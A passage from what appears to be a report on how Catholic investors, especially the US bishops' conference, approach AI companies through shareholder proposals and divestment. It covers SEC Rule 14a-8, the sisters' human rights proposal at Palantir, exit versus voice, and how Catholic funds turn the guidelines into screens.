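If a proposal wins only a minority of the vote, the company is free to ignore it, reopen talks, or publish a shorter report than the shareholder wanted. Proxy advisers put some pressure on boards to respond. Glass Lewis's 2025 voting guidelines, for example, called for boards to talk to shareholders about any proposal that won more than about 30 percent of the vote. Below that level, the company risks little except bad publicity and another proposal the next year.

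### Who may file a resolution

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires companies to print proposals from eligible shareholders under a regulation called Rule 14a-8. Since the SEC last changed the thresholds, in 2020, a shareholder has needed to own one of the following:

- at least $2,000 of the company's shares for at least three years
- at least $15,000 for at least two years
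- at least $25,000 for at least one year

A diocese that bought $10,000 of Nvidia shares two years ago would have to wait another year to file a proposal. The rule does not allow it to qualify sooner by combining its shares with another diocese's. A diocese that owned Nvidia only through a mutual fund could not file, because the fund is the shareholder. The filer must also keep enough shares to qualify until the annual meeting, so an institution that files in December must hold them until the following spring or summer.

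These thresholds are deliberately low, and a convent can meet them as easily as a pension fund. The harder obstacle used to be the company's right to leave out certain proposals, such as those about its ordinary business. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) explains that a company that wanted to omit a proposal could ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff indicated whether it would object. Shareholders could argue their side, and both sides got an answer without going to court.

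The SEC has now ended that service. *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny et al., 2026) reports that in November 2025 the staff said they would not give substantive answers for the 2025–2026 season, with one narrow exception. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering altogether. Companies still have to follow the rule, but they now decide whether a proposal qualifies, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue.

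SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks the change has gone well. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports his evidence from the first season, when companies excluded proposals at about the same rate as before and shareholders filed only six lawsuits over exclusions. The steady exclusion rate is reassuring, but the small number of lawsuits is harder to interpret, because a religious order with $2,000 of shares could rarely justify paying a lawyer, even if it had a good case.

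The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes to go further by abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. A representative of Atkins told Ballotpedia that he believes the rule may exceed the SEC's authority and intrude on state law. In *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), Josh Zinner, who heads the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, called the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders". He argues that shareholder engagement produced many policies that companies now regard as good practice. The thresholds above apply until the SEC adopts a final rule.

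State law can limit who may submit shareholder proposals. Since 2025, for example, Texas has let certain public companies require a shareholder to own $1 million in shares, or 3 percent of the voting shares, before submitting one. Few religious orders own that much stock in any one company.

Even where state law let a small shareholder raise a proposal at the meeting, the SEC's plan would make it harder to win votes. Most shareholders vote by authorizing the company's managers to cast their votes as instructed. Unless those shareholders opted out, the plan would give managers wider power to decide how to cast their votes on a proposal that the company had left out of its materials. If an order of sisters presented such a proposal at the meeting, the managers could vote against it on behalf of thousands of shareholders who had never read it.

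### The sisters' proposal at Palantir

The best-documented religious campaign over AI in 2026 targeted Palantir, whose software combines and analyzes data for governments, armies and companies. Global Sisters Report (2026) notes that in 2025 the company won a contract to develop surveillance systems for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order that owns Palantir shares, filed a shareholder proposal in December 2025. It worked with Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a group that helps religious investors press companies for change.

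The sisters asked Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of how its products affect or could affect people's rights. Their concerns included the use of Palantir's software to track immigrants, predict crime and merge personal data from different government departments. *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, an entry in the database of PRI, a large network of responsible investors, quotes the request for a report "at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information".

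Palantir printed the proposal, and its board recommended voting against it. The board argued that an assessment would provide no "materially useful information" and cited its duty of confidentiality to customers. It has also described press reports about its work as misleading. The sisters' partners replied that an independent assessment would be the best way to correct such reports.

The campaign attracted much larger investors. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), 34 investors with more than $336 billion in assets wrote to the board in May. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted for the proposal, as did New York City's pension plans and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. But the 34 investors had less leverage than $336 billion suggests. A group of 34 investors, apparently the same one, owned about $156 million of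 Palantir shares, less than 0.05 percent of that amount.

Shareholders rejected the proposal on 3 June 2026, at a meeting that lasted less than 20 minutes. They also rejected a second proposal, from the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), the Lutheran benefits provider Portico and the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, a Catholic order. PRI's *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies* describes a request for an independent report on how Palantir finds out whether customers use its defense products to violate human rights or the laws of war.

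Palantir still refuses to carry out the assessment, saying that binding confidentiality agreements prevent it. Those agreements may justify withholding details of a contract with an intelligence agency, but they are a weaker reason to publish nothing, because the proposal let the company omit proprietary information and some of its government contracts are already public. In October the sisters refiled the proposal for the 2027 meeting.

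### Thirteen percent or 56 percent

Palantir's official filing reported about 13 percent support for the sisters' proposal. The sisters' partners say it received 56 percent of the votes from shareholders who are not insiders. Both figures can be right because the second excludes insiders' votes.

One of Palantir's three classes of stock, class F, gives the founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel just under 50 percent of the voting power, even if they own far less than half of the company. To estimate how everyone else voted, Investor Advocates for Social Justice assumed the insiders had cast all their votes against the proposal and subtracted those votes from the total. The table shows what the two percentages imply for every 1,000 votes cast.

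| | For | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0 | 768 | 768 |
| Other shareholders | 130 | 102 | 232 |
| All shareholders | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The 130 votes for the proposal are 13 percent of 1,000 and 56 percent of 232. The founders hold 50 percent of the voting power, but insiders cast a larger percentage of the votes, probably because insiders also own other shares and many outside shareholders did not vote.

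The 56 percent figure is an estimate from a group that campaigned for the proposal. It assumes that every insider voted against the proposal, which is reasonable because the founders had little reason to oppose their own board. If any insider voted for it or did not vote, support among other shareholders was below 56 percent. PRI records 12.47 percent in favor rather than 13, possibly because the two sources treat abstentions differently, but the table would look much the same with that number.

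Although the 13 percent figure determines whether the proposal passed, the 56 percent figure is better evidence of what outside investors think. It covers only those who voted, however, and it does not show that most outside shareholders want Palantir to leave immigration enforcement, because the proposal asked only for a report.

Stockman (2026) reports that shareholders rejected all five proposals that Catholic sisters promoted that year. The most successful asked General Motors to report on how well its policies respect the rights of Indigenous peoples, and it won 14.8 percent of the vote. That was slightly more than the result at Palantir, where most outside investors supported the sisters but the founders hold half the votes. General Motors has no such founders, and most of its outside investors opposed the sisters.

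### Child safety and data centers

CBIS has pressed technology companies over children's safety since 2017, including through resolutions at Verizon, AT&T, Meta and Alphabet. It judges this work by changes to products and does not give the resolutions' vote shares. The changes it lists are better tools for detecting abuse, more safety features for messaging, and limits on how strangers can contact minors on some platforms.

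These are real improvements for children. CBIS does not claim sole credit for them, and it is hard to know how much shareholders contributed. Parents, journalists and legislators were pressing the same companies, and dozens of American states sued Meta over harm to young users in October 2023. Under that pressure, the companies would probably have changed something even without a letter from CBIS. Shareholders may have influenced which changes came first, or helped employees who already wanted them.

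The early work at telephone companies is also relevant to how far down the supply chain to look. Verizon and AT&T mostly carry other companies' content, much as a cloud provider runs other companies' models. CBIS evidently thought such companies could help address a harm they had not created. Shareholders might similarly ask a cloud provider how it responds when it learns that a customer's chatbot has sexual conversations with children.

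Other religious investors have turned to AI's energy use. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) filed a resolution at Meta about AI's growing energy demand and the data centers the company plans to build. Katie Carter, who directs the church's shareholder work, explained the reasons on an ICCR webinar. According to Presbyterian Outlook, she said that Meta's direct emissions from its data centers' energy use had risen 223 percent since 2019 and Alphabet's total emissions had risen 51 percent. The two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but both show emissions growing despite the companies' public commitments to clean energy. A shareholder can reasonably ask how the companies intend to keep those commitments.

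The results of a resolution on energy are easier to check than those of a resolution on dignity. Meta can measure its electricity use and emissions, and shareholders can compare the figures from year to year. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a chatbot respects a lonely teenager, which is one reason shareholders so often ask for tests and reports instead.

### Hope of success when founders control the votes

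The sisters had no hope of winning the vote at Palantir. Before its shares began trading in 2020, the company warned investors that its founders could "effectively control the outcome of matters requiring stockholder approval". Founders who defend such arrangements say that control lets them plan for the long term without worrying about impatient investors, but it also shields them from pressure by long-term shareholders.

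Two other important AI companies have similar structures. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so a resolution he opposes can get no more than about 39 percent. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet. No shareholder has that much power at Microsoft, Nvidia or Apple. In 2024, a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, for a report on Apple's use of AI got 37.5 percent of the votes. It failed, but its supporters could have won by persuading more investors.

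Rule 14a-8 also makes it hard for shareholders of founder-controlled companies to keep resubmitting a proposal. A company can leave out a proposal if an earlier one on the same subject received less than 5 percent of the votes the first time, 15 percent the second time or 25 percent the third. The sisters easily passed the first threshold. If insiders again cast 768 of every 1,000 votes in 2027, the sisters would need about 65 percent of the remaining votes to pass the second. At a third vote with the same split, even unanimous support from outside shareholders would produce only 23 percent, and Palantir could then omit the proposal for several years. The sisters' most realistic way to avoid this is a higher turnout among outside shareholders.

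Shareholders can still succeed without winning a majority. Sister Susan Francois, the order's treasurer, told Global Sisters Report that the goal was not simply to win, and that a strong vote could push Palantir back into talks about whether it follows its own human rights policy. Founder control can help, since a founder who changes his mind can order the assessment right away. At a company with scattered ownership, the investor might have to persuade the board, the managers and several large funds.

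If a founder cannot lose a shareholder vote, something else has to persuade him to change his mind. Pressure could come from customers, employees or large investors who sell their shares. A European health service, for example, could make a published assessment a condition of its contract. The Dutch pension fund ABP sold its Palantir shares before the meeting, and New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, has urged the company to commission an independent review. As of October, none of this had persuaded Palantir to change its position.

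An investor claiming "reasonable hope" could therefore fairly be asked to name the change it wants and someone who has both the power and a reason to make it. The possibility that a founder will have a change of heart should not be enough, because that possibility never disappears. By this standard, the Microsoft sisters had good grounds for hope in 2021. The Palantir sisters had some in December 2025, when nobody knew how outside investors would vote, and the result justifies a second attempt. If Palantir refuses again after another strong vote and does not offer to talk, it will be hard to call the hope reasonable.

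The sisters do not have to meet the USCCB's condition because they are a religious order. But the same reasoning would apply to the USCCB, and to the Catholic-branded funds that Pan found holding Palantir shares, if they wanted to justify keeping the shares as a way to press the company for change.

### Whether engagement is worth the effort

Critics of engagement have a good case that it is too slow. CBIS pressed two private prison companies for six years before it sold their shares, and AI companies change their products much faster than prison companies do. The sisters waited about six months between filing their proposal and the vote. A developer can replace a model in that time, so a request about one chatbot may be out of date before anyone votes on it. Requests about how a company tests all its models, or how it chooses its customers, stay relevant longer.

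Companies can also easily ignore engagement, and investors can easily fake it. Outsiders seldom know what, if anything, an investor asked for in a private meeting. A fund manager can hold a friendly annual call with Nvidia, describe it to clients as active ownership and keep one of the most profitable shares in the world. The manager may do this sincerely, since people who would lose money by selling tend to find reasons for hope. The 2021 condition also lets investors judge their own chances of success.

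Investors would find this excuse harder to use if they published more. They can announce what they asked for, how they voted and the date on which they will decide whether to sell. They can also ask someone with no financial stake in the investment to judge the progress. Confidential talks sometimes achieve more, since managers may agree in private to changes they would resist in public. Investors can still report afterward how many companies agreed to their requests and how many they gave up on.

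The main argument for keeping the shares is that an investor who sells gives up its vote, possibly to a buyer who will never use it on this subject. At Palantir, for example, four large asset managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, own more than 22 percent of the company. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites a 2025 report by Majority Action, another shareholder group, which found that BlackRock and Vanguard opposed all or nearly all shareholder proposals that year. If religious investors sold their shares to such funds, the next proposal would get fewer votes, and perhaps nobody would file it.

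By filing a shareholder proposal, a religious order with a stake that could be as small as $2,000 can make a very large company state its position in an official document. Palantir already had a human rights policy and many critics when the sisters filed theirs. It has since given shareholders its reasons for refusing an assessment, and they can examine those reasons.

This information would be especially useful to the USCCB when it applies its new AI exclusion. A human rights assessment would provide some of the evidence it needs, so in doubtful cases it makes sense to ask for one before deciding to sell. The argument for asking first is weaker if the public record already shows a grave wrong, because the investor doesn't need a report to establish it.

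Before the June meeting, Francois asked why her order would want to "make money off of companies that are harming those who are vulnerable". Critics of engagement ask her the same question. The sisters filed again in October, so they must keep enough shares to qualify until the 2027 meeting, and they will benefit from any gains Palantir makes before then.

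## What refusing to invest costs and what it achieves

An investor who refuses to own Palantir gives up those gains. The USCCB can forgo only so much, because the 2021 guidelines require it to seek a reasonable return, defined as one that matches the market or at least lets the conference meet its duties. Miller (2022), writing in the Jesuit magazine *America* while share prices were falling, took this requirement to mean that investing for profit "can be considered a Catholic virtue".

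Published accounts of the 2026 text do not mention this definition. Christian quotes a passage about "good value" that suggests the bishops still expect a return, but the passage gives no benchmark, so the definition can be attributed only to the 2021 guidelines.

The two halves of the definition can lead to different answers. Suppose a diocese has $100 million for priests' pensions and pays out $5 million a year. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the fund has to earn about 7.5 percent to keep its value. If it earns 9 percent in a year when the market returns 12, the diocese has fallen short of the market but can still pay its priests. If the fund loses 9 percent while the market loses 10, it has beaten the market but is far below the return it needs. A diocese that wants to exclude profitable companies will therefore find it easier to justify the decision by its duties than by the market,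 at least while markets are rising. Because pensions run for decades, a single year's return is not enough to judge the decision by either standard.

### How much of the market is AI

Excluding tobacco companies has never made a fund differ much from the American stock market, because they are a small part of it, but AI companies are a large part. On 11 October 2026, Bianco (2026) calculated in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. On his chart of earlier market manias, only the railroad boom of the nineteenth century reached a higher concentration.

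The figure depends on what counts as AI-related. Bianco uses a list from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan that includes 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The 2026 exclusion would not cover a power company just because it sells electricity to data centers. But the technology sector's share of the index, a narrower measure, is also high. The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026) reported in June that this share was well above its level in the dot-com bubble, and that investors were wary of a setback in AI.

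An investor who excluded all 41 companies could invest in only about half of the market by value. The table shows how this could affect a $100 million fund over one year, using Bianco's weights and invented returns.

| | AI-related companies | Other companies | Whole index | Fund without AI | Effect of excluding AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising market | +25% | +8% | +16.3% | +8% | $8.3 million less |
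| Falling market | −40% | −10% | −24.6% | −10% | $14.6 million more |

The difference is AI's weight in the index multiplied by the gap between the two groups' returns. In the rising year that is 48.68 percent of 17 points, or 8.3 points.

Whether the exclusion pays off financially depends on how long the boom lasts. If one rising year is followed by one falling year, the fund without AI ends with $97.2 million and the index fund with $87.7 million. After three rising years and a falling one, the index fund ends with $118.5 million and the fund without AI with $113.4 million, assuming that AI's weight stays the same. Nobody knows how many rising years remain, so a treasurer who excludes AI because he expects a crash is making a financial bet and should not describe it to his bishop as an ethical policy.

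The USCCB's own exclusion would cost far less than this in most years, because it covers only companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. If an excluded company makes up 1 percent of the index and beats the rest by 17 percentage points, the $100 million fund forgoes $170,000. If a company with the same lead makes up 8 percent, the fund forgoes $1.36 million. Because the cost rises with the company's size, investors have a reason to be lenient with the largest ones.

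Norway's sovereign wealth fund has already faced this problem. It excludes companies on ethical advice, and for years the exclusions changed its returns very little. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Norway hesitated even though its fund is worth around two trillion dollars and has no immediate pension payments to make, so it would be understandable if a diocese hesitated too.

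AI companies' past gains are also a poor guide to what excluding them will cost. If investors already expect these companies to do well, today's share prices reflect that, and the companies have to do better than expected to beat the market again. An investor who excludes them is sure to have a less diversified portfolio, which will do much better than the market in some years and much worse in others.

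### How selling could hurt a company

Divestment is supposed to work by lowering a company's share price. Suppose a company is expected to earn $10 a share every year, and investors want a return of 8 percent. They will pay $125 for a share, because $10 is 8 percent of $125. If many investors refuse to own the company, the others have to hold more of it than they would like, and they will want a higher return for the added risk. If they want 10 percent, they will pay only $100.

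The company's cost of capital, meaning the return it has to offer investors, has risen from 8 to 10 percent. To raise $1 billion, it must now issue ten million new shares instead of eight million, so its existing owners are left with a smaller share of the company. A data center that would earn 9 percent is no longer worth building. If changing its conduct would bring the objectors back, the company's managers would have a financial reason to change it.

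All of this depends on how far the cost of capital moves. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, a paper they first circulated in 2021. If the targeted companies' shares are about as volatile as the market, their result comes to approximately:

**Rise in cost of capital = P × s × (1 − ρ²) × f ÷ (1 − f)**

P is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds. The targeted companies make up a fraction s of the market, and investors who refuse to hold their shares own a fraction f of invested wealth. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. When ρ is close to 1, other investors can treat the two groups of shares as substitutes, so they will buy whatever the objectors sell at almost no discount.

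Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the effect on companies' cost of capital was less than 0.005 of a percentage point, based on the amount of socially conscious money they could identify. They also detected no change in the cost of capital of companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible firms. They calculated that objectors would need to own more than 80 percent of investable wealth to raise a company's cost of capital by a full percentage point.

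Catholic institutions own much less than that. Nobody publishes a total for American dioceses, religious orders, hospitals, universities and charities, but $350 billion in American shares is a generous guess. In a market worth $70 trillion, that is 0.5 percent. Suppose all of these institutions refused to own any of Bianco's 41 companies. With a risk premium of 5 percent, a market share of 49 percent and an assumed correlation of 0.7, the formula gives:

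**5% × 0.49 × 0.51 × 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = about 0.006%**

A company that needed to earn 9 percent on a $10 billion data center, or $900 million a year, would now need to earn about $900.6 million. The real effect is larger because AI shares are more volatile than the market, but no board would cancel a data center even if the effect were three times as large. A rule that excluded only a few of the companies would have a smaller effect.

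The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that other investors readily buy the shares that objectors sell. Many index funds and pension funds hold fixed proportions of shares and do not respond to a small discount. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argued in 2021 that demand for shares is much less flexible than standard models assume, and that moving a dollar from bonds into the stock market raises the market's value by about five dollars. Moving money from some shares to others has a smaller effect. If the price of AI shares fell by 1 percent for every 1 percent of them that objectors sold, a complete Catholic exit would lower it by about 0.5 percent, which is less than AI shares often move in a single morning.

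The best evidence that shunning companies can affect their share prices comes from tobacco, alcohol and gambling. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that universities, religious organizations and pension funds held less of these companies than of comparable ones, and that the shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more. Shunning could explain the extra return, since a lower share price means a higher return for those who buy. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later found that the extra return disappears once one accounts for how profitable these companies are and how little they invest, so shunning may not have been the cause.

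If Hong and Kacperczyk are right, a boycott that lowers a company's share price makes it harder for the company to raise money, but it also lets other investors buy the shares at a discount. The more the boycott lowers the price, the more return a diocese gives up by taking part.

Refusing to invest can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue reported in 2023 that when heavily polluting companies had to pay more for capital, they polluted more, apparently because companies short of money put off improvements that take years to pay for themselves. Nobody has shown the same for AI, but safety testing costs money and delays sales, so a developer running out of cash might well cut it first.

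Refusing to supply new money is more likely to influence a company than selling existing shares. A chatbot start-up with three investors cannot easily replace one of them, and a company that borrows to build data centers must persuade lenders again whenever its loans come due. An established company that funds its projects from profits is barely affected when another shareholder sells. A Catholic university may therefore have more influence by declining to put a modest sum into a venture capital fund than a large diocese has by selling its Alphabet shares.

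### Exit compared with voice

Economists call selling "exit" and using a shareholder's rights "voice", terms from Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, a company can keep harming outsiders or pay to stop. Investors own small stakes in many companies, and some care at least a little about other people as well as their own returns.

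Suppose an AI developer could spend $100 million on safeguards that would prevent $500 million of harm to its users. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would pay $100 of the cost. Anyone who gives even slight weight to strangers' welfare should accept that loss to prevent so much harm, and vote for a proposal requiring the safeguards. If most shareholders do, the proposal passes and the company has to comply.

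Exit works in the model only if the objectors' sales lower the company's value by more than $100 million, because managers want a high share price and will not pay for the safeguards otherwise. As the price falls, investors who care only about money buy more, which limits the fall. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voice produces the socially best result whenever a majority of investors are even slightly responsible, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If the majority are purely selfish, exit does more than voice, but neither usually achieves the best result.

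Their case for voice depends on votes that bind the company and on a majority that can outvote everyone else. Outside shareholders at Meta and Palantir have neither. If Mark Zuckerberg voted purely for profit, exit would be the better of two weak strategies at Meta. Microsoft and Nvidia fit the argument better, although large fund managers cast many of the votes there and may not share their clients' concerns.

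Research on actual engagement shows encouraging but modest results. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 requests on environmental, social and governance matters that one large asset manager made to American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 percent succeeded. The companies' shares did better than expected in the year after a successful request and no worse than expected after a failed one, so asking seems not to have cost the investors anything. However, the asset manager chose its own targets, judged its own success, and was much larger than any diocese. Still, a success rate of nearly one in five compares well with a 0.006 percent change in the cost of capital.

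Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's conclusion also supports the USCCB's 2021 maxim about investing where change is possible, but it does not support holding shares and doing nothing with them.

### Stigma and politics

The campaign against apartheid, the most famous example of divestment, seems to have achieved little through share prices. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that neither the pressure on American companies to leave South Africa nor the sale of their shares by universities and pension funds had much visible effect on the companies' value.

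Supporters can accept that finding and still say the campaign worked. It put apartheid on the agenda of hundreds of universities, churches and city councils, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto. Banks also put pressure on the country. Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its South African loans in 1985, other lenders followed, and South Africa could not pay its debts on time. Chase acted partly because of unrest in South Africa, but customers and shareholders in the United States had been pressing American banks about these loans for years.

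In a 2013 report on fossil fuels, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University reviewed earlier divestment campaigns over tobacco, Darfur and South Africa. They judged the direct financial effects to be small and stigma to be the greater danger to a company, since it can put off customers, employees and suppliers. Almost every campaign they examined had also led to restrictive laws. That is the strongest evidence for divestment, but public anger at apartheid could have produced both the divestment and the sanctions, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the campaign.

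Private prisons are a more recent case. In 2019, after protests by activists, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and several other banks said they would stop financing the industry. GEO Group later replaced some of its debt with new notes that paid more than 10 percent, far above the rates on the old debt. The banks' withdrawal was only part of the reason, because interest rates were rising generally and the Biden administration had ordered the Justice Department not to renew its private prison contracts. Politics later helped GEO, whose shares rose by more than a third in a day after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

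For AI companies, stigma might matter most to the staff. Skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then decided not to renew the contract, although no shareholder vote forced it to. A Catholic engineer who hears that the bishops will not invest in her employer may ask harder questions at work, and this could matter more than the money the bishops withdraw.

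Campaigns that lead to laws also tend to make narrow demands. Legislators could impose trade sanctions on South Africa, and banks could stop lending to private prisons, but neither can meet a demand to stop investing in AI, at least while nearly half of the index depends on it. A demand that no company offer sexualized chatbots to children would be much easier to turn into law, but legislators may act on it without any divestment. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents testified about their children's deaths.

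### Changing the company or keeping clean hands

People may refuse to invest in a company because they want to change it or because they want no part in what it does. Hale gives the second reason when he writes that the bishops intend to "stop profiting" from private prisons. Someone can refuse for that reason without expecting CoreCivic to close any cells as a result.

Nearly all of the research on divestment concerns the first reason, changing how a company behaves. If the USCCB sold an AI company's shares in the hope of making the company safer, Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate would be a serious objection. The conference would have to explain how stigma or legislation would make the company safer when the effect on its share price could not. The estimate would be irrelevant if the conference sold the shares because the Church should not profit from a grave wrong.

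The estimate weakens one version of the clean-hands argument, the objection that shareholders contribute to a company's wrongdoing, because it suggests that their contribution is usually tiny. It doesn't affect the objections to profiting from that wrongdoing or giving scandal.

Evidence about the investor's own costs matters whichever reason the investor has for refusing to invest. A conference that refuses a company on principle still has to pay its own employees' pensions. Private prison companies are a tiny fraction of the market, so the cost of excluding them is easy to bear, and the USCCB could do so on principle without asking whether exclusion would change them. The cost of excluding Microsoft or Nvidia would be much harder to bear. A bishop who wanted to exclude either of them would need to be confident that the wrong was grave and that the company was closely involved, because he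 would be asking retired priests and parish schools to share the cost.

An investor with both reasons may also find that they conflict. At a company where a shareholder vote has a realistic chance of succeeding, selling means the investor no longer profits from the company but also loses its vote. The investor could keep a minimal stake for filing resolutions and sell the rest. A diocese with $1 million in such a company could keep $25,000 of shares, enough to file a resolution after holding them for one year under the current federal rule, and give up almost all of the profit. It would lose most of its votes, but those votes would not have decided the result.

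## How Catholic funds apply the guidelines, and the case of Palantir

Many dioceses and religious orders buy funds from managers who promise to follow Catholic teaching, and those managers decide whether to invest in a company like Palantir. At a London conference on Catholic investing in 2024, the head of the Vatican bank said that many bishops, and especially many members of religious orders who manage money, have little idea how to make their investments consistent with their faith, according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican bank head, experts promote faith-consistent investment funds* (2024). CBIS and Knights of Columbus Asset Advisors, two firms that such people turn to for help, supported the conference.

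Buyers can learn less from the word "Catholic" in a fund's name than they might expect. In *Faith-based funds are growing but label hides a fragmented market*, Born (2026), an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, warns that a Catholic fund may be more like an ordinary ESG fund, which considers companies' environmental, social and governance records, than like another Catholic fund. Born puts the worldwide market for religious funds of all kinds at almost $200 billion.

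### From the bishops' text to a portfolio

An index provider that wants to sell a Catholic version of the S&P 500 first turns the bishops' policies into screens that a computer can apply. "Weapons inconsistent with Catholic teaching," for example, becomes a list of products, each with a revenue limit. A data firm then researches which of the 500 companies make the listed products. The provider removes the companies that fail the screens and recalculates the weights of the rest, and a fund that tracks the index buys shares in those that remain. Finally, a proxy adviser writes rules for voting the fund's shares.

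People make judgments at each step, and a company can pass because of how someone classified it. S&P and MSCI, which maintain the most widely used classification of industries, list Palantir under application software, along with Adobe and Salesforce. A weapons screen limited to the defense industry would therefore miss Palantir. Data firms also distinguish companies that make weapons from those that sell other products and services to armies, and the index provider decides whether its screen covers both.

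Some managers make more of the judgments themselves. CBIS has three internal groups that turn moral principles into investment practice, including a Charisms Council (a charism is the particular spirit of a religious order). Knights of Columbus Asset Advisors takes advice from Grabowski, the moral theologian. A theologian can consider a company that fits no category, but clients must then rely on a judgment that is harder to check than a revenue limit, which anyone can compare with the company's accounts.

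The proxy adviser Egan-Jones says in *Faith-Based* that its Catholic voting policy is "governed by" the USCCB's guidelines. It would probably favor a request for a human rights report. ISS, a much larger adviser, has its own Catholic policy. A white paper from The Catholic University of America, *Conformity of Institutional Shareholder Services' (ISS) Catholic-Faith Based Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2024), compared that policy with the 2021 guidelines more than two years after the bishops approved them. Until someone makes such a comparison, a diocese has to rely on the adviser's own claim that its votes follow the bishops' guidelines.

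Firms also have a commercial reason to find that the bishops agree with them. After the 2021 vote, Inspire Investing, which sells what it calls biblically responsible funds, published a paper by Schwarzenberger titled *Catholic Bishops’ New Investing Guidelines Move Closer to Inspire’s Approach*. The title presents the firm's existing screens as the standard the bishops were approaching, though it may be accurate.

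The Catholic products on sale when the bishops voted in November 2026 followed the 2021 text. Egan-Jones had published its 2026 policy in December 2025, and CBIS's current list of weapons exclusions dates from mid-2026. Revised screens may take some time. In March 2022, four months after the previous revision, CBIS's *Observations on The USCCB’s Updated Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines* (2022) reported that its investment team was still analyzing the text. At the same pace, managers would be updating their screens in the spring of 2027. Until then, a diocese whose fund "follows the USCCB guidelines" should ask whether that means the 2021 or the 2026 version.

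### How *Mensuram Bonam* differs

Many Catholic managers also use *Mensuram Bonam*, which the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a Vatican body, released in 2022. The academy wrote it for Catholic investors everywhere, while the USCCB wrote its guidelines for its own portfolio and lets others use them. Grabowski finds that the two documents cover the same moral ground, although *Mensuram Bonam* appears to have more categories. The main difference is that *Mensuram Bonam* gives less specific criteria for deciding when to sell a company's shares and when to engage with it. For example, the 2021 guidelines set a 10 percent limit on selling contraceptives, which a manager can copy. A manager who works only from *Mensuram Bonam* has to settle more of these questions alone.

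*Mensuram Bonam* also recommends that active investors vote on a company's policies, talk to its managers, and sell if neither produces results. Grabowski summarizes this sequence as "vote, voice, and exit." The USCCB takes a similar approach to companies with mixed records, but on the gravest matters its 2021 policies prohibit investing at all.

Both documents set stricter standards than an ordinary ESG rating. The Vatican academy warns that a company can score well on ESG criteria while selling a product incompatible with the faith. For example, a software company might earn a good environmental score because it runs no polluting factories, regardless of how customers use its software.

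Grabowski points out that neither document is itself an exercise of the Church's teaching authority. He regards the USCCB's guidelines as more than suggestions because they apply authoritative teaching, but applying that teaching requires prudential judgment. Two faithful managers can therefore accept the same teaching on war and disagree about whether to own Palantir.

### The weapons policies

Two policies in the 2021 text cover weapons and war. Under III.1, the USCCB does not invest in companies that make weapons inconsistent with Catholic teaching, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and indiscriminate weapons such as anti-personnel land mines. According to Grabowski, the bishops allow investment in companies that produce weapons for "hunting and/or legitimate military or law enforcement organizations." A company that makes army rifles can therefore qualify, unless it also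 makes land mines.

Policy III.2 calls for engaging with technology companies linked to warfare rather than excluding them, so the USCCB can own their shares. The 2021 text also favors pressing for limits on the production and sale of weapons.

CBIS excludes manufacturers of nuclear weapons, assault weapons, certain large weapons, small arms for civilian customers and key components of small arms. It would therefore exclude a company that makes hunting rifles, although the USCCB's policy would not. CBIS calls autonomous weapons and AI-enabled warfare "a grave moral frontier," but its exclusions cover only hardware.

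Press accounts of the November 2026 vote mention no change to III.1 or III.2, so both probably survive in some form. But the revision draws on *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Pope Leo sets three conditions for the use of AI in war. The USCCB summarizes them in a separate resource on the encyclical:

- A human being must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility.
- Lethal force must remain under responsible human control, and nobody may delegate it to an automated process.
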